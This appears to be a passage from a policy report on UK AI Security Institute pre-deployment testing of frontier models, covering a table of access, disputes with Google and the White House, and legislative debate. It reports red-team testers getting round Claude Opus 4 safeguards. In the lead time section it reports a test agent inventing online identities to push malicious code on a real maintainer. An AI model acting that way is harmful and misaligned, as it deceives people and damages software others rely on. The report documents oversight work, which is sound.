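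In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released a model without giving the Institute a chance to test it first. Here too, the government did not criticise the company directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A spokesperson said that the Institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

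## Which models were tested before release

Neither the government nor the Institute appears to have published a full list of the models that the Institute tested before release. Outsiders have to compile one from press reports and from model cards or system cards, in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests. Some cards name outside testers. According to TIME, OpenAI and Anthropic each mentioned a test by the Institute in the documents for a major launch. But *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) described Meta's card for Llama 4 as brief and limited in detail. Companies occasionally disclose more after a launch. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising an account by Anthropic, reported that British and American government testers had attacked the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

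In the table below, "confirmed" means the company or the Institute has publicly acknowledged the fact, and "reported" means it comes from the press or another third party. The table leaves out many releases, so a model's absence isn't evidence that the Institute didn't test it.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Pre-deployment access? | Status and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Yes | Reported: three unnamed people, TIME |
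| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | No | Reported: Politico |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | Apparently not | Reported: four unnamed people, Politico |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown: Politico's sources said "not yet" in April |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Yes | Confirmed by the company: TIME |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | October 2024 | Very probably | Reported: inferred from TIME |
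| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | Yes | Confirmed by the company: TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | No, only after release | Confirmed by the company: TIME |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown: brief model card, Nolan |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown: tested, but timing unclear, Burges Salmon |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown: no safety report by late August 2025, TIME |
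| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Yes | Reported: a parliamentary question, UK Parliament |

The entry for Gemini Ultra is probably more reliable than its anonymous sourcing suggests. TIME presented the test as news in January 2025, but Digital Watch had already named the model in February 2024, and Politico had named Gemini that April. However, the three outlets may have relied on some of the same people. Two of TIME's sources also said the test found no significant new risks.

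The entries for Llama 3 and GPT-4o differ because of timing. Meta launched Llama 3 in the same week that Politico published its report, which left almost no time for a test. OpenAI launched GPT-4o more than three weeks after the report. The quickest kind of test described in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* takes one to two weeks, including checks and a written report, so there would have been time for one.

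TIME reported that the British and American institutes had recently tested "a version of Claude" together, but it did not distinguish between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They almost certainly tested the October version, because the American institute had signed its agreement with Anthropic only in August. That agreement was for access before deployment, so the joint test probably came before the release.

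### The figure of 16 models

The Institute published a much larger number in November 2024, when Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that its staff had "conducted evaluations on 16 models". The 16 include both models tested before release and models already available to the public, which the Institute regularly evaluates to get "a snapshot of the frontier". Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the Institute to test their most advanced models.

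TIME identified at least three models tested before release: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The number may well be higher, because the Institute's *Early lessons* refers to "several" such tests. At least four of the 16 models were probably the public models that the Institute tested in April 2024. The number tested before release was therefore most likely between three and twelve, and no public information narrows that range.

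The figure also doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. Ilott and Leung described automated question sets, attacks by experts, and trials that measure whether a model helps novices with a potentially harmful task. They did not say how many of the 16 models went through each, so a model that answered a few hundred automated questions may count the same as one that specialists studied for weeks.

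### Checking Hogarth's two claims

In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the Institute had started testing "models from leading AI companies" before release. The record supports his claim that testing had started. Google released Gemini Ultra to the public on 8 February, three days after his report, so the Institute could have been testing it when he wrote.

The plurals in Hogarth's statement, "models" and "companies", are less well supported. No second model in the table fits the date. Anthropic was the obvious candidate for a second company because Claude 3 was due in a month, but by all accounts the Institute did not get that model before its release. The next pre-release test on record is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four months later. "Models" might still be accurate if Google had supplied more than one version of Gemini. "Companies" is less likely to be accurate, because Politico reported in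 April that only Google DeepMind had allowed such testing. If Politico was right, Hogarth was wrong on this point, unless he was counting a company that had agreed to a test but not yet handed over a model.

His May 2024 phrase, "real engagement from the leading companies", is more accurate, partly because it is a weaker claim. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later and disclosed then that the Institute had tested it. Given how long the Institute needs for even a light test, Anthropic had probably agreed to give access by two or three weeks after Hogarth's report, and perhaps before it. He was therefore right about Anthropic, even though Politico had accurately reported a month before his report that the company had yet to give access. He was also right about Google DeepMind.

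The first model OpenAI is known to have shared was o1, previewed in September 2024, so talks in May are plausible but undocumented. There is almost no evidence for Meta. Clegg had said that the company dealt mainly with the American institute, and the table lists no Meta release to which the British institute had early access. The phrase fits two of the four main developers well and probably fits a third.

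### The government's reply to the Commons committee

In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for much of the information in this table. The government's reply, which the committee published in January 2025, seems to contain none of it. According to Whittaker's summary of the reply, *Governance of AI*, the government wrote that the Institute was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. The government does not appear to have named any tested model or any company that had refused access.

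Commercial sensitivity is a poor reason for withholding all the names. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own launch documents, so ministers could have repeated those two names without revealing secrets. Commercial sensitivity is a better reason for not naming companies that refused access, since naming them might have ended negotiations.

Negotiations were evidently still going on 19 months after Sunak announced the June pledge. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, reports that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after deployment. The government may have been replacing informal arrangements with written ones, or extending them to more companies.

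The reply also included promises to give the Institute a legal basis and to consult on binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. But in February 2025, according to TIME, reports emerged that the government had delayed its plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

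Google DeepMind had been the first company to give the Institute early access to a model, so its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a surprise. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In April, Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested it, and a spokesperson replied without answering the question. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and, on 28 April, a longer document that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

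On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the Seoul summit. Under those commitments, companies promised to report their safety assessments publicly and to explain whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. The parliamentarians therefore complained mainly about secrecy, not about a failure to give early access.

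Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute only after the model's release on 25 March. A spokesperson also told both Fortune and TIME that Google's models undergo safety checks, including by the Institute, "as part of our development process", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Anyone who read only this second statement, which Nolan quoted, would probably have concluded that the Institute tested the model before its release.

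Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in April that the March version was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. If deployment means the full launch, the Institute may still have tested the model in time. But Google had already offered the experimental version to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. A test that started after that could not protect them from any problems it found, so the table entry is "no".

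The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. They also wanted it to name every government agency and outside tester for each release, with exact dates. If every developer did this, a table like the one above would not need anonymous sources.

### Lead time, depth and effect

Even a confirmed "yes" in the table doesn't show how good the access was. None of the sources for these entries gives the date the Institute received a model. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that rigorous testing to tight timelines was a key challenge, "particularly pre-deployment". It described three tiers of testing: light, automated tests that staff can run in a few days; one or two weeks of tests that include manual work, if the first tests raise concerns; and, in serious cases, several weeks of intensive study by experts. If a company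 handed over its model five days before launch, the Institute would have time for only the lightest tier, but the entry in the table would still be "yes".

In a statement about its work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, the AI Security Institute said that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including tools that are not public and details of how the safeguards work. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the companies' filters against hacking switched off. In one run, an agent using Mythos invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Testers could easily have missed this behaviour if they had only been able to chat with the finished product. However,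 these exercises do not establish what access the Institute had to the models of 2024. The Star reported in 2026 that the Institute's researchers still receive no information about how companies train their top models.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are the best public example of the testing's effect. The government testers found several ways round the safeguards, and Burges Salmon reported that Anthropic changed the design of its protections as a result. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's team of simulated attackers, told The Star that companies try to fix what his team finds and "report something back to us". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. These accounts are good evidence that testing improves products, but there seems to be no public example of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of the Institute's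 findings.

### Access in 2026

The table's entry for Gemini 3 comes from the parliamentary question that drew the "running commentary" refusal in January 2026. The questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had provided early access to that model. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not confirm this, but said the Institute aimed to publish results where it could.

Narayan was more forthcoming six months later. eWEEK reported that he said in evidence to Parliament on 8 July that the Institute already received pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three companies that made the June 2023 pledge. In eWEEK's account, he did not include xAI or Meta, and the word "core" leaves open whether there were lesser models that the Institute did not see. Even so, his statement is clearer about which companies cooperate than anything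 Hogarth published.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, the Institute was the only government body outside America to receive Mythos for safety testing. The Institute published its findings six days after the announcement, so if its tests still took as long as they had in 2024, it must have received the model before Anthropic announced it.

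The arrangement broke down in September, this time because of the American government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until American officials had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give the Institute Mythos 5.1, and the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

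The request lasted only a few weeks, at least in public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with the Institute early, but were not obliged to.

### Still no legal duty

As of early December 2026, no British law requires a company to give the Institute access. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The MPs praised the Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

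On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and that a British law might leave the country without their technology. The government prefers to seek common international safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

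Both sides can cite the events of September. Anthropic did not give the Institute Mythos 5.1, which supports the MPs' later warning about relying on voluntary cooperation. But a British law would not have removed the White House's request. Anthropic would have had to choose between the two governments, or it could have satisfied both by keeping the model out of Britain, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.
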